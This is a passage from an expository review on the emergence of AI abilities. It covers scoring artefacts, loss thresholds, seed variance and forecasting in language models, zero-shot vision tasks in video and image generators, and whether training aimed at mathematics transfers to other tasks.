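Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was still flat. But on three tasks with written answers, scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, also rose suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these scores distort gradual change too. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

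They claim that some reported cases are artefacts, not that large models cannot acquire abilities suddenly. A smooth score may also be unsuitable for some practical purposes. If the correct total is 8,316 and a model writes 3,316, three of the four digits are right, but an accountant can't use the number. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that in many practical and policy settings the score that matters may be all-or-nothing.

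### Thresholds in training loss

Model size is only a rough guide to how much a model has learned, since a small model trained for longer can learn more than a larger one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted scores against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

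On eight of the twelve datasets, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores rose smoothly from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset in English and Chinese. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. After that, scores rose gradually rather than jumping.

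A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^β

where L∞ is the loss that no model can get below, and N₀ and β are positive constants. The loss reaches a threshold η when N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/β). Every smaller model guesses, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout.

Du and colleagues then scored the exam questions in two continuous ways. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean the models had learned anything about the questions. Their argument compares two models that both ignore the question:

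- The first always gives option A a probability of 1. It is wrong on three questions out of four, and each wrong answer scores 1² + 1² = 2, so its average is 1.5.
- The second gives each option a probability of 0.25. It scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question.

Lower Brier scores are better, so the second model appears far superior to the first, although it is no better at the task. The models that Du and colleagues trained scored below 0.75 only after passing the threshold.

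The same problem may affect one of the results in the Mirage paper. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculated that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uninformed guessing on those tasks, so there would still be a threshold. Their calculation relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

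The choice of score therefore can't explain every threshold. It is less clear what the models lacked before they reached one. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are harder, since exam questions require broader knowledge than finding an answer in a given article does.

### The same practice for every model

Practice with multiple-choice questions seems to be part of the explanation for MMLU. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test during training, for example by adding exam-style questions to the pretraining data or choosing the data mixture by its effect on test scores. It does not involve the test's own questions, and they regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

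For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. After this, they found no significant difference between older and newer models.

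To see how practice affected the thresholds, they tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning. Without practice, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² training operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly one-seventeenth of the computation and the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A straight line fitted to scores against the logarithm of computation explained 63 per cent of their variation without practice and 95 per cent with it. GSM8K showed a similar pattern.

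Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not remove the jump on MMLU, but changing the question format made a large difference. Normally, the model reads four lettered options and chooses a letter. A cloze test instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Scores on cloze questions rose more smoothly with computation, and the newer models lost their lead even though no model was fine-tuned. When the team converted two other cloze tests to lettered options, the newer models gained a lead there too.

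A small model may therefore know some of the answers and still score 25 per cent because it can't match them to their letters. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the tests on which Du and colleagues found smooth improvement also used multiple-choice exam questions in a similar prompt format.

The practice experiments are direct evidence about the by-product claim, because they change what a model has trained on and measure the effect. A short round of fine-tuning on questions from other tests could hardly teach the contents of 57 exam subjects, so most of the knowledge behind the MMLU scores probably came from ordinary pretraining. Practice contributed much more to the ability to show that knowledge in a multiple-choice test. The GSM8K results are harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach mathematics as well as the format of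 the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could not inspect the training data of most of the newer models, so they inferred that these models had been trained more on data relevant to the test tasks. To test this, they fine-tuned copies of the older models on such data. The fine-tuned copies outperformed the originals by roughly as much as the newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both the copies and the originals removed the gap between them.

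### Training runs that differ only by chance

Charts of score against model size usually show one training run per size, because large runs are expensive. But the result of a run depends partly on its random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the 40-digit numbers and one that mostly failed.

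For example, if 10 per cent of runs succeed at one model size, and 40, 70 and 95 per cent at the next three, the average score rises steadily. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size will probably see one or more failures followed by successes, and where this jump appears will depend on chance. In the actual experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. With the same data and settings, some random seeds produced a smooth curve and others a sudden jump.

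The addition task also had a minimum model size. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied width rather than depth. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a chart with one run per size would probably have overstated the minimum. The runs still fell into two groups when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

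Because training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, the team used the pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, repeating this with 80 seeds. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some runs scored 25 per cent or more on MMLU, while others scored close to zero because, here too, they failed to follow the test's format and did not give valid answers. When questions made up more than 20 per cent, or when the model had 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs reached about 25 per cent or better.

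Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar role for chance in ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. Every model with at least 160 million parameters learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed.

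Within a single run, the probability of the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. At the same point, some attention heads began to focus on the previous token and others on the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version after the jump and imposed them on the version before it. The earlier version gained most of the improvement. The jump therefore reflected a real change inside the model, though chance affected when it happened.

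### Suddenness and training are separate questions

The addition models trained on the very task they were tested on, apart from the length of the numbers, and still showed jumps. A jump is therefore no evidence that a model acquired an ability without training for it. Smooth improvement is no evidence of such training either, since the models that Du and colleagues trained on general text improved smoothly at answering general-knowledge questions. All four combinations occur:

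| | Smooth improvement | Apparent jump |
|---|---|---|
| Training aimed at the task | MMLU after 64,000 practice questions (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) | Addition in small transformers (Zhao and colleagues) |
| No training aimed at the task | General-knowledge questions (Du and colleagues) | Three-digit sums in GPT-3 (Wei and colleagues) |

The bottom row describes what the developers intended, since ordinary training text can contain both trivia questions and sums.

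Wei and colleagues say emergent tasks are unpredictable partly because they are "not explicitly included in pre-training". Their charts show only the effect of scale, so they cannot support this claim.

Much of the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly therefore doesn't bear on the claim that they are by-products of general training. Even if GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, the model could have learned it from sums in its training text or from more general patterns. The thresholds in loss and the differences between seeds don't show which it was either.

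*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* discusses a more relevant study by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, pretraining produces a few general skills as by-products, and many of the abilities on lists like Wei and colleagues' are applications of those skills.

### Predicting an ability from smaller models

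Sudden jumps in ability matter a great deal for forecasting, whether or not developers trained for the ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that if a small increase in size or training can bring a new and possibly hazardous ability, tests of smaller or partly trained models offer limited assurance about the final one.

Snell and colleagues developed a forecasting method from the observation that practice moves the threshold to weaker models. It works as follows:

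1. The team takes several saved versions of a language model, all of which still guess on the test.
2. They fine-tune each version on different amounts of task data, D. With more data, weaker versions begin to beat chance.
3. They fit a formula to all the scores:

   score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Here L is a version's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and E(D) is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The fit determines A, B, k, α and C.
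4. They reduce D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. E(D) is then the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

On four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. In some cases the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold. The tests were retrospective, since larger models had already crossed all four thresholds. Fourfold is also a small increase compared with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which multiplied the number of parameters alone by more than a hundred. The method also requires task data for fine-tuning. Some of the most useful results came from only a few hundred examples, but even that many may not exist for an ability that nobody has thought of.

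The results on random seeds suggest that a forecast should cover both how likely a run is to acquire the ability and how well a successful run will perform, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. Two developers could follow the same plan and get different results, at least near the threshold.

A forecast also has to specify the series of models and the measurement it covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats emergence as specific to both. The models in a series may differ in size, training time, data diversity or amount of post-training. An ability can have a threshold in one series and not in another, as happened on MMLU when the older models received practice.

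Researchers could also look for early signs inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that an ability can appear suddenly even when its mechanism developed gradually, in which case researchers might detect the mechanism first. The Pythia experiments are less encouraging, because the attention patterns appeared at about the same time as the ability to continue the sequence, as far as anyone can tell from versions saved 1,000 training steps apart.

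## Video generators given tasks they were not trained for

Companies build video generators to make clips for films, advertisements and social media. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (September 2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Google's video generator Veo 3 could also do many tasks that researchers normally build separate systems for, such as outlining objects, sharpening blurred photographs and finding a way through a maze. They expect video models to become general-purpose tools for machine vision, as language models did for text.

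### Learning to remove noise

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to recover clips from random noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, describe a common version. Training works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses a real clip into a smaller set of numbers, x₀.
2. The training program draws random noise ε and a level t between 0 and 1, and mixes clip and noise: x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε.
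3. The network receives x_t, t and a text description of the clip, and estimates the difference v = ε − x₀.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of this estimate.

Because x_t = x₀ + t · v, a good estimate of v is enough to recover the clip. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the user's text. Wan 2.1, an open model, normally takes 50 steps.

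Suppose a training clip shows a ball rolling behind a crate and out the other side. The network can repair most pixels from their neighbours if there is little noise, but when there is a lot, it helps to track the ball while it is hidden and predict that it will come out at about the same speed. Estimating how far away things are helps too, because near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones when the camera moves sideways.

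Wang and colleagues argue that this training forces a model to learn geometry, object permanence and physical interactions, which repeats the breadth argument. However, an imperfect generator can make clips that look good but break the laws of physics. In one Veo 3 clip, for example, a falling glass doesn't break and ends up standing upright on the floor.

### What Veo 3 could do

Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and the model generated an eight-second clip. For edge detection, for example, they asked for all edges to turn into black outlines while everything else faded to white.

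The team generated 18,384 videos, 744 of them for a survey of 62 tasks with 12 attempts each. In the survey, they judged success by eye and took even one success as a sign that the model had the ability. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 attempts but coloured a black-and-white one correctly only once. It used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium in 11 attempts, but in 10 of those the tool passed through the glass.

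The other videos, some from the older Veo 2, were used to measure performance on seven tasks. The table shows four of the results, each for the best of ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90, best specialist |
| Segmentation: overlap with the correct outlines of objects (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73, Google's image editor Nano Banana |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | 14%, Veo 2 |
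| Lining up all the animals in a picture, without losing or adding any | 93% | 69%, guessing the number |

The segmentation test used 50 easy pictures with one to three large objects. The other three tasks were image editing, completing symmetrical patterns and solving visual analogies. In a visual analogy, the model is shown how one object changes and has to change another in the same way. Veo 3 could copy a change of colour or size, but on reflections and rotations it did worse than guessing at random among the three possible answers.

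### What best-of-ten scoring inflates

A maze counts as solved here if at least one of ten videos shows a valid path. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model with a 14 per cent chance of solving a maze on each attempt has a 78 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Veo 3 may therefore have solved as few as one maze in seven on a single attempt, if all the mazes were equally hard. Allowing ten attempts also raises the score from guessing. The animal pictures contain one to nine animals, so a single random guess at the number is right 11 per cent of the time, but ten independent guesses include the right number 69 per cent of the time.

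Best-of-ten scoring is reasonable when people can recognise a good answer without having the correct one. A program can check whether a path crosses a wall, so someone who needs a maze solved could generate ten videos and keep a valid one, using ten times the computation. Nobody can pick the best of ten edge maps this way, because scoring them requires the correct map. A specialised edge detector also gets only one attempt, so the video model trails it by more than the difference between their scores of 0.77 and 0.90.

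Some scores also use the best frame of each video. An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second has 192 frames, so the segmentation score of 0.74 comes from comparing 1,920 frames from ten clips with the correct outlines for each picture and choosing the best. The team also reports scores for the last frame, but these can be too low because Veo 3 tends to keep animating the scene after finishing the task.

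Other features of the tests lowered Veo 3's scores. Its edge maps often included real edges, such as tyre profiles and foliage, that the official maps left out, and these counted as errors. Wiedemer and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better instructions might produce better results. That is fair if it means what someone could get from the model with enough effort, but the best-of-ten figures greatly overstate what a user gets from one request.

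A majority vote among the attempts would not require an answer key. On reflections and rotations, however, Veo 3's majority-vote results got worse as the number of attempts grew, so its mistakes were systematic. It usually reflected or rotated the object, but along the wrong axis.

### Was it really not trained for this?

Wiedemer and colleagues write that, apart from removing noise, developers do not explicitly train video models for any of the perception tasks in the survey. They do not describe Veo 3's training videos, so their claim is about what the developers intended. Videos from the web plausibly include photo-editing lessons, maze games and demonstrations of segmentation software, much as the English web pages used to train GPT-2 included French sentences with translations. Only Google could search the training videos for such clips or retrain the model without them.

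One of Veo 3's results may reflect its training data. The model segmented objects better when the instruction asked for a green background than for a white one, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.66. The team suggests that this is because green screens are common in video. If so, the model was relying partly on familiar footage in which people and objects already stand out against plain green.

A language model may also have solved some of the tasks. Google's service rewrites each instruction with a language model before the video generator receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the solutions to small Sudoku puzzles probably came from the language model. As a control, they gave pictures of three key tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images. It could not reliably solve the mazes, complete the symmetrical patterns or steer a robot to a marked area. This is good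 evidence that the video generator did much of the solving on these three tasks, but it doesn't show which model solved the others. Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when given the mazes as text.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The team tried ten instructions for completing a half-empty grid so that its right side mirrored the left. On random patterns, the best wording succeeded in 68 per cent of cases and the worst in 4 per cent, a gap of 64 points. On recognisable shapes, the gap was 40 points. The worst wording did not mention symmetry, so part of the gap comes from an unclear request. But another instruction explicitly specified a mirror image and succeeded in only 8 per cent of cases on random patterns.

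A good score may partly reflect the search for a good prompt. The main symmetry test used the wording that ranked second of ten on both kinds of pattern, so its result is less purely zero-shot.

### Longer tasks and stricter scoring

A month later, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave a more sceptical assessment. Its benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 tasks in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting and medical images. Each model made six videos per task, and the score was their average rather than the best of the six. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every video from 0 to 4 on five criteria, two of which appear in the table.

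| Model | Overall | Following the instruction | Visual stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 1.72 | 0.59 | 2.32 |
| Veo 3 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 1.89 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 1.41 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Kling v1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 2.43 |

The models were much better at producing steady pictures than at following instructions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are "not yet reliable" as zero-shot reasoners and that patterns rather than principles drive their behaviour. Veo 3 could rotate a flat figure by a small angle, but in more complex scenes it often rotated the figure in three dimensions instead. In a test of object handling, it generated a new cucumber instead of using the one in the picture.

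The benchmark has about five tasks per category, too few to show much about any one skill, and it relies on an automatic grader. Its results do not really contradict the Veo 3 study. Both teams found successes on short, simple tasks, and the benchmark's averages are much lower partly because its tasks were harder and its team did not pick out the best attempts.

Later models still have trouble with tasks that take many steps. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video generators on 27 kinds of task, mostly in realistic scenes. It multiplied a score for reaching the goal by a score for following the rules, so a clip in which nothing moves gets no credit for following them. Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. The benchmark kept only tasks that at least one leading model solved and at least one failed in a trial. Middling scores are therefore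 partly a result of the design, and the differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores.

*Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) reports that video diffusion models settle on a route through a maze early in the process of removing noise. Success drops sharply when the route reaches about 12 steps. *VGI-Bench* likewise reports that later stages of noise removal mostly refine the initial solution and seldom correct a mistake in it. This evidence from inside the models points away from the suggestion by Wiedemer and colleagues that a video model might reason from frame to frame, as a language model can reason by writing out intermediate steps.

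Developers can train the missing skills directly. *OpenCoF* (2026) argues that general video collections contain too few demonstrations of reasoning tasks, and reports considerable gains on four benchmarks after fine-tuning an open generator on 17,000 videos of such demonstrations. In *Reasoning via Video* (2025), a model fine-tuned only on easy mazes also got better at harder ones, though it had by then been trained to solve mazes.

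### A task invented for the test

Researchers who can't inspect the training data can instead invent a task that it is very unlikely to contain. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, did this with a rule for scrambling colours. If r, g and b are the red, green and blue values of a pixel, from 0 to 255, the new values are

r′ = 255 − b, g′ = g, b′ = (r + 128) mod 256

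A pixel with the values (200, 50, 30) becomes (225, 50, 72), for example. The team tested Gemini Omni 1.1, a newer Google model, and measured how far its output was from the correct picture.

When given a full description of the rule in words but no examples, the model usually did worse than if it had left the picture unchanged. Adding one example to the prompt reduced the error in 31 of 32 still-image prompt layouts, and using four examples instead of one reduced it further in 28 of the 32. So the model could not do this unfamiliar task zero-shot, but it could use examples. An example that showed a scrambled picture without the original helped nearly as much as a complete pair. Since a scrambled picture alone doesn't reveal how the colours changed, much of the benefit came from showing the model what a correct result looks like.

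The colour rule is also hard to follow from a description, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the zero-shot failure. Examples also helped with several ordinary vision tasks, including surface normals, where the model colours each point by the direction its surface faces. One example is enough to show which colours stand for which directions. More examples sometimes made the results worse, because the models blended elements from several of them into one picture. Hochlehnert and colleagues found similar learning from examples in Seedance 2.5, but acknowledge that neither model yet rivals systems trained for these tasks.

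### Fine-tuning a generator to estimate depth

Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 for a depth map, which shows how far away each point is, but at best it separated the foreground from the background. The model may have lacked information about depth, or it may have had that information but been unable to present it as a depth map.

Fine-tuning can help distinguish between these explanations. Wang and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, fine-tuned the open video generator Wan 2.1 to make a system called GenCeption. It takes a clean clip instead of a noisy one and runs the network once instead of 50 times. A text prompt selects the task, and the system outputs another video whose colours represent depth, surface direction or an object's outline. For some tasks, such as locating people's joints, it outputs coordinates instead.

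The main training set consists of 7,500 computer-generated clips, in which 800 digital people perform 200 recorded motions. The team added three public synthetic datasets for depth. Only one task, outlining an object the user describes in words, used real videos for training.

The largest version matches or beats specialist systems on many tests, most of them on datasets it had not trained on. The team did, however, use MeViS for training, a dataset in which people describe objects by their motion. There, a version trained only to outline described objects scored 70.0, compared with 60.3 for the best earlier system, which was also built on Wan 2.1. On one film dataset, the average error in estimating surface direction was 29.7 degrees, compared with 30.3 for the best specialist. A model trained on several tasks together did about as well on these two tests but somewhat worse at estimating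 depth.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned other video networks on the same 7,500 clips to compare kinds of pretraining. V-JEPA, like its successor V-JEPA 2, predicts features of the hidden parts of a clip, while VideoMAE V2 reconstructs the hidden parts themselves. The error is the average difference between predicted and true depth, as a fraction of the true depth.

| Pretrained network | Parameters | Depth error |
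|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 0.281 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 0.154 |
| Wan 2.1, small | 1.3 billion | 0.122 |
| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | 0.093 |

The small version of Wan 2.1 is close in size to VideoMAE V2, so size probably explains little of the difference between those two. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that learning to generate video matters in itself. But the networks were pretrained on different videos, and Wan 2.1 already had the components to output a full picture for every frame, which suits this task. The comparison does not include V-JEPA 2.

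With the additional synthetic datasets, the large version's error fell to 0.071, lower than that of two leading depth systems, Depth Anything 3 (0.096) and D4RT (0.082), and slightly higher than that of a third, VGGT-Ω (0.067). Wang and colleagues say GenCeption used 7 to 500 times less training data. By their count, it used 1.23 million frames, about 70 times fewer than D4RT (about 86 million) and 490 times fewer than VGGT-Ω (about 600 million). These figures all exclude pretraining, and a video generator needs an enormous amount of it. Someone who can download Wan 2.1 does need less data, but the whole process, including pretraining, may not.

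These results are strong evidence that pretraining on video produces features useful for seeing. A network with the same design but random starting parameters learned almost nothing from the same clips. This is expected with so small a dataset, since Kaiming He and colleagues found training from scratch competitive only with plenty of target data. GenCeption also handled animals, robots and groups of people in the team's examples, although its main training clips each showed a single human. A few thousand clips of digital people can't have taught it what animals look like, so that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

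GenCeption's ability to estimate depth comes from both pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining made depth much easier to learn. Fine-tuning then changed the network's parameters using correct depth maps for thousands of clips, which taught it to measure depth and express it in a fixed colour code. The results therefore do not show that Wan 2.1 could estimate depth before fine-tuning.

### How much was there before fine-tuning

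*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger claim, based on work with still images. Google researchers continued to train the image generator Nano Banana Pro on its original data, mixed with a small proportion of vision tasks. The resulting model, Vision Banana, gives its answers as pictures. For example, a user can ask it to color a skateboard pure yellow, and a program then locates the skateboard by finding the yellow pixels.

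Vision Banana scored 69.9 for labelling every pixel of street scenes, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3, a leading segmentation system. It also narrowly beat the best specialist models on average at estimating depth and surface direction. People still liked its ordinary pictures about as much as the original generator's, preferring them in 53.5 per cent of comparisons for new images and 47.8 per cent for edits.

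Gabeur and colleagues call these results "zero-shot transfer", but they use the term differently from the Veo 3 study. Their model was trained on the tasks, though not on the benchmarks' training data. In the comparison with SAM 3, neither system had trained on the street scenes, and a specialist model that had trained on them scored 84.2.

They argue that Nano Banana Pro already understood images and that the extra training only unlocked this. Something similar happens with video. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *First Frame Is the Place to Go for Video Content Customization* that an open generator could sometimes take several separate objects from its first frame and combine them in a new scene, if the prompt contained the right phrase. Usually the objects changed or disappeared. After fine-tuning on at most 50 videos, the generator did this much more reliably, and people ranked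 its clips first in 81 per cent of comparisons, against 3 per cent for the original model. In the rare cases where the original succeeded, its clips looked much like those of the fine-tuned version.

Unlocking is harder to establish for Vision Banana because Google has not released the model or its data. Other models had labelled the web pictures used in the extra training, so some of the skill may have come from those models. Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the approach with public generators and data in *Open Vision Banana*. They needed at least 2.1 million training pairs, which is a lot of extra training, although the set also included ordinary image-generation data to preserve the original abilities. Their larger model scored 65.6 on the street scenes in a single pass. It reached 73.9 when it labelled each picture 20 times with different colour codes and took a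 majority vote for each pixel, which doesn't require knowing the correct labels.

Jadon and colleagues also compare test scores from before and after fine-tuning. In the test, a model has to outline what an indirect question refers to, such as the place where a piano player should sit. Their smaller generator, with 4 billion parameters, scored 18.5 before fine-tuning and 41.2 after. When a language model first turned each question into a plain description, the score rose from 24.1 to 67.9. Most of this model's skill at the task therefore appeared only with training on such tasks.

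The unmodified Nano Banana Pro, by contrast, scored 70.2 on the original questions, and Vision Banana later reached 79.3 with help from a language model. Most of the ability was therefore present in Google's generator before the extra vision training. Google has not disclosed what Nano Banana Pro had already been trained on, so it is unclear whether the ability formed as a by-product of making pictures.

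## How much of today's language models is trained with a use in view

Test scores for language models, like those for Google's image generators, reflect both the first broad round of training and everything developers did afterwards. Andrew Ng described this later work in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter published on 17 December in The Batch (2025), the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI.

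Ng grants that language models are more general than earlier AI systems, each of which could do only one thing, such as predict house prices or play Go. The public web covers so many subjects that a model trained on it can be useful for a wide range of tasks. But he considers people far more general. He says a model pretrained on the entire public web still struggles with some writing styles that many editors could adopt, and cannot reliably use simple websites. Once laboratories had used nearly all the open text on the web, progress became harder, and they turned to improving their models one subject or task at a time.

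### Data and practice made to order

To improve a model's knowledge of a programming language, or of a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate a large amount of text about it. They then remove duplicates and poor passages, and paraphrase some of the rest. Ng calls this a data-centric approach, a name he also gave his 2021 campaign for better factory datasets.

In Ng's description, many abilities have their own datasets, but all the data go into one generalist model. This doesn't fit either of Memisevic's two ways of using data. A bank can benefit from the finance data. A user with an unrelated request might benefit too, if what the model learns from one dataset carries over to other tasks.

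For tasks that consist of actions, such as using a web browser, text alone is not enough. Developers build what Ng calls RL gyms, simulated environments in which a model practises a narrow set of tasks by reinforcement learning. Training in such an environment might work like this:

1. Programmers build a copy of a grocer's website and write a task, such as ordering two kilos of tomatoes for Friday.
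2. The model attempts the task several times by clicking and typing.
3. A program checks the final order and gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If attempt i gets reward rᵢ, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on

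Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will produce a success in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore requires a model that can already do the task occasionally, though developers can start with easier tasks and work up.

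Training a model for a particular use also depends on having a way to check its work. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, argues that most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets, and that most work depends too much on context for a program to grade easily. Even with a record of how a skilled person did a job well, it is hard to tell whether another approach would have worked better or worse. Ho expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years.

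Ho is starting a business that makes such data, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast. One of his first products covers complex analyses in bioinformatics, where he puts the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 30 per cent.

Ng gives no figure for how much of a current model's training is done with a use in view. Even a token count would be a poor guide to the importance of this training, because a small amount of data can account for much of an ability, as translations did in the smallest version of PaLM, and a large amount may add little to what a model has already learned from other data.

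### Whether aimed training spreads

If training on one task improves many others, a laboratory can aim at a few skills and still get a broadly capable model. Mathematics is a good test of this, because developers train heavily on it and a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other subjects. Models tuned with reinforcement learning transferred better than models fine-tuned on written solutions, regardless of their size or family.

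Those models differed in many other ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems by different methods:

- **Copying solutions.** A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote out solutions. The team kept those with correct answers and fine-tuned the smaller model to reproduce them token by token.
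- **Reinforcement learning.** The smaller model wrote its own solutions, and GRPO rewarded it for correct final answers.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The results for copying are from the version in which the larger model wrote out long reasoning. That version did better at mathematics than one with shorter solutions.

| Test | Before | Copying solutions | Reinforcement learning |
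|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
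| Recognising invented statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all eight of the other scores. Training the model to copy solutions improved two and lowered six, some drastically. So training aimed at one skill can improve others, but it can also damage abilities the model already had, even when the training problems are the same.

The size of the spread is harder to judge. Huan and colleagues summarise it with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics:

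index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of about 80 suggests that most of the gain from reinforcement learning carried over to the other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and medicine), but planning accounts for almost nine-tenths of the combined relative gain. The planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, an increase of 511 per cent, while the other three rose by between 7 and 37 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised those three scores by an average of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 26 points in mathematics. Copying solutions raised the same three by an average of 0.9 points.

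Some of the low scores probably also reflect the format of the models' answers rather than their ability. HaluEval questions normally require a yes or no, so guessing should get about half of them right. A score of 2.3 per cent suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. The starting score of 10 per cent for questions about a text also seems too low to reflect the reading ability of a model this size. Part of the benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore have been practice at finishing with a clear answer, much as practice with multiple-choice questions raised MMLU scores. The experiment did not include a model trained only on answer format, which would have helped to separate this effect from gains in ability.

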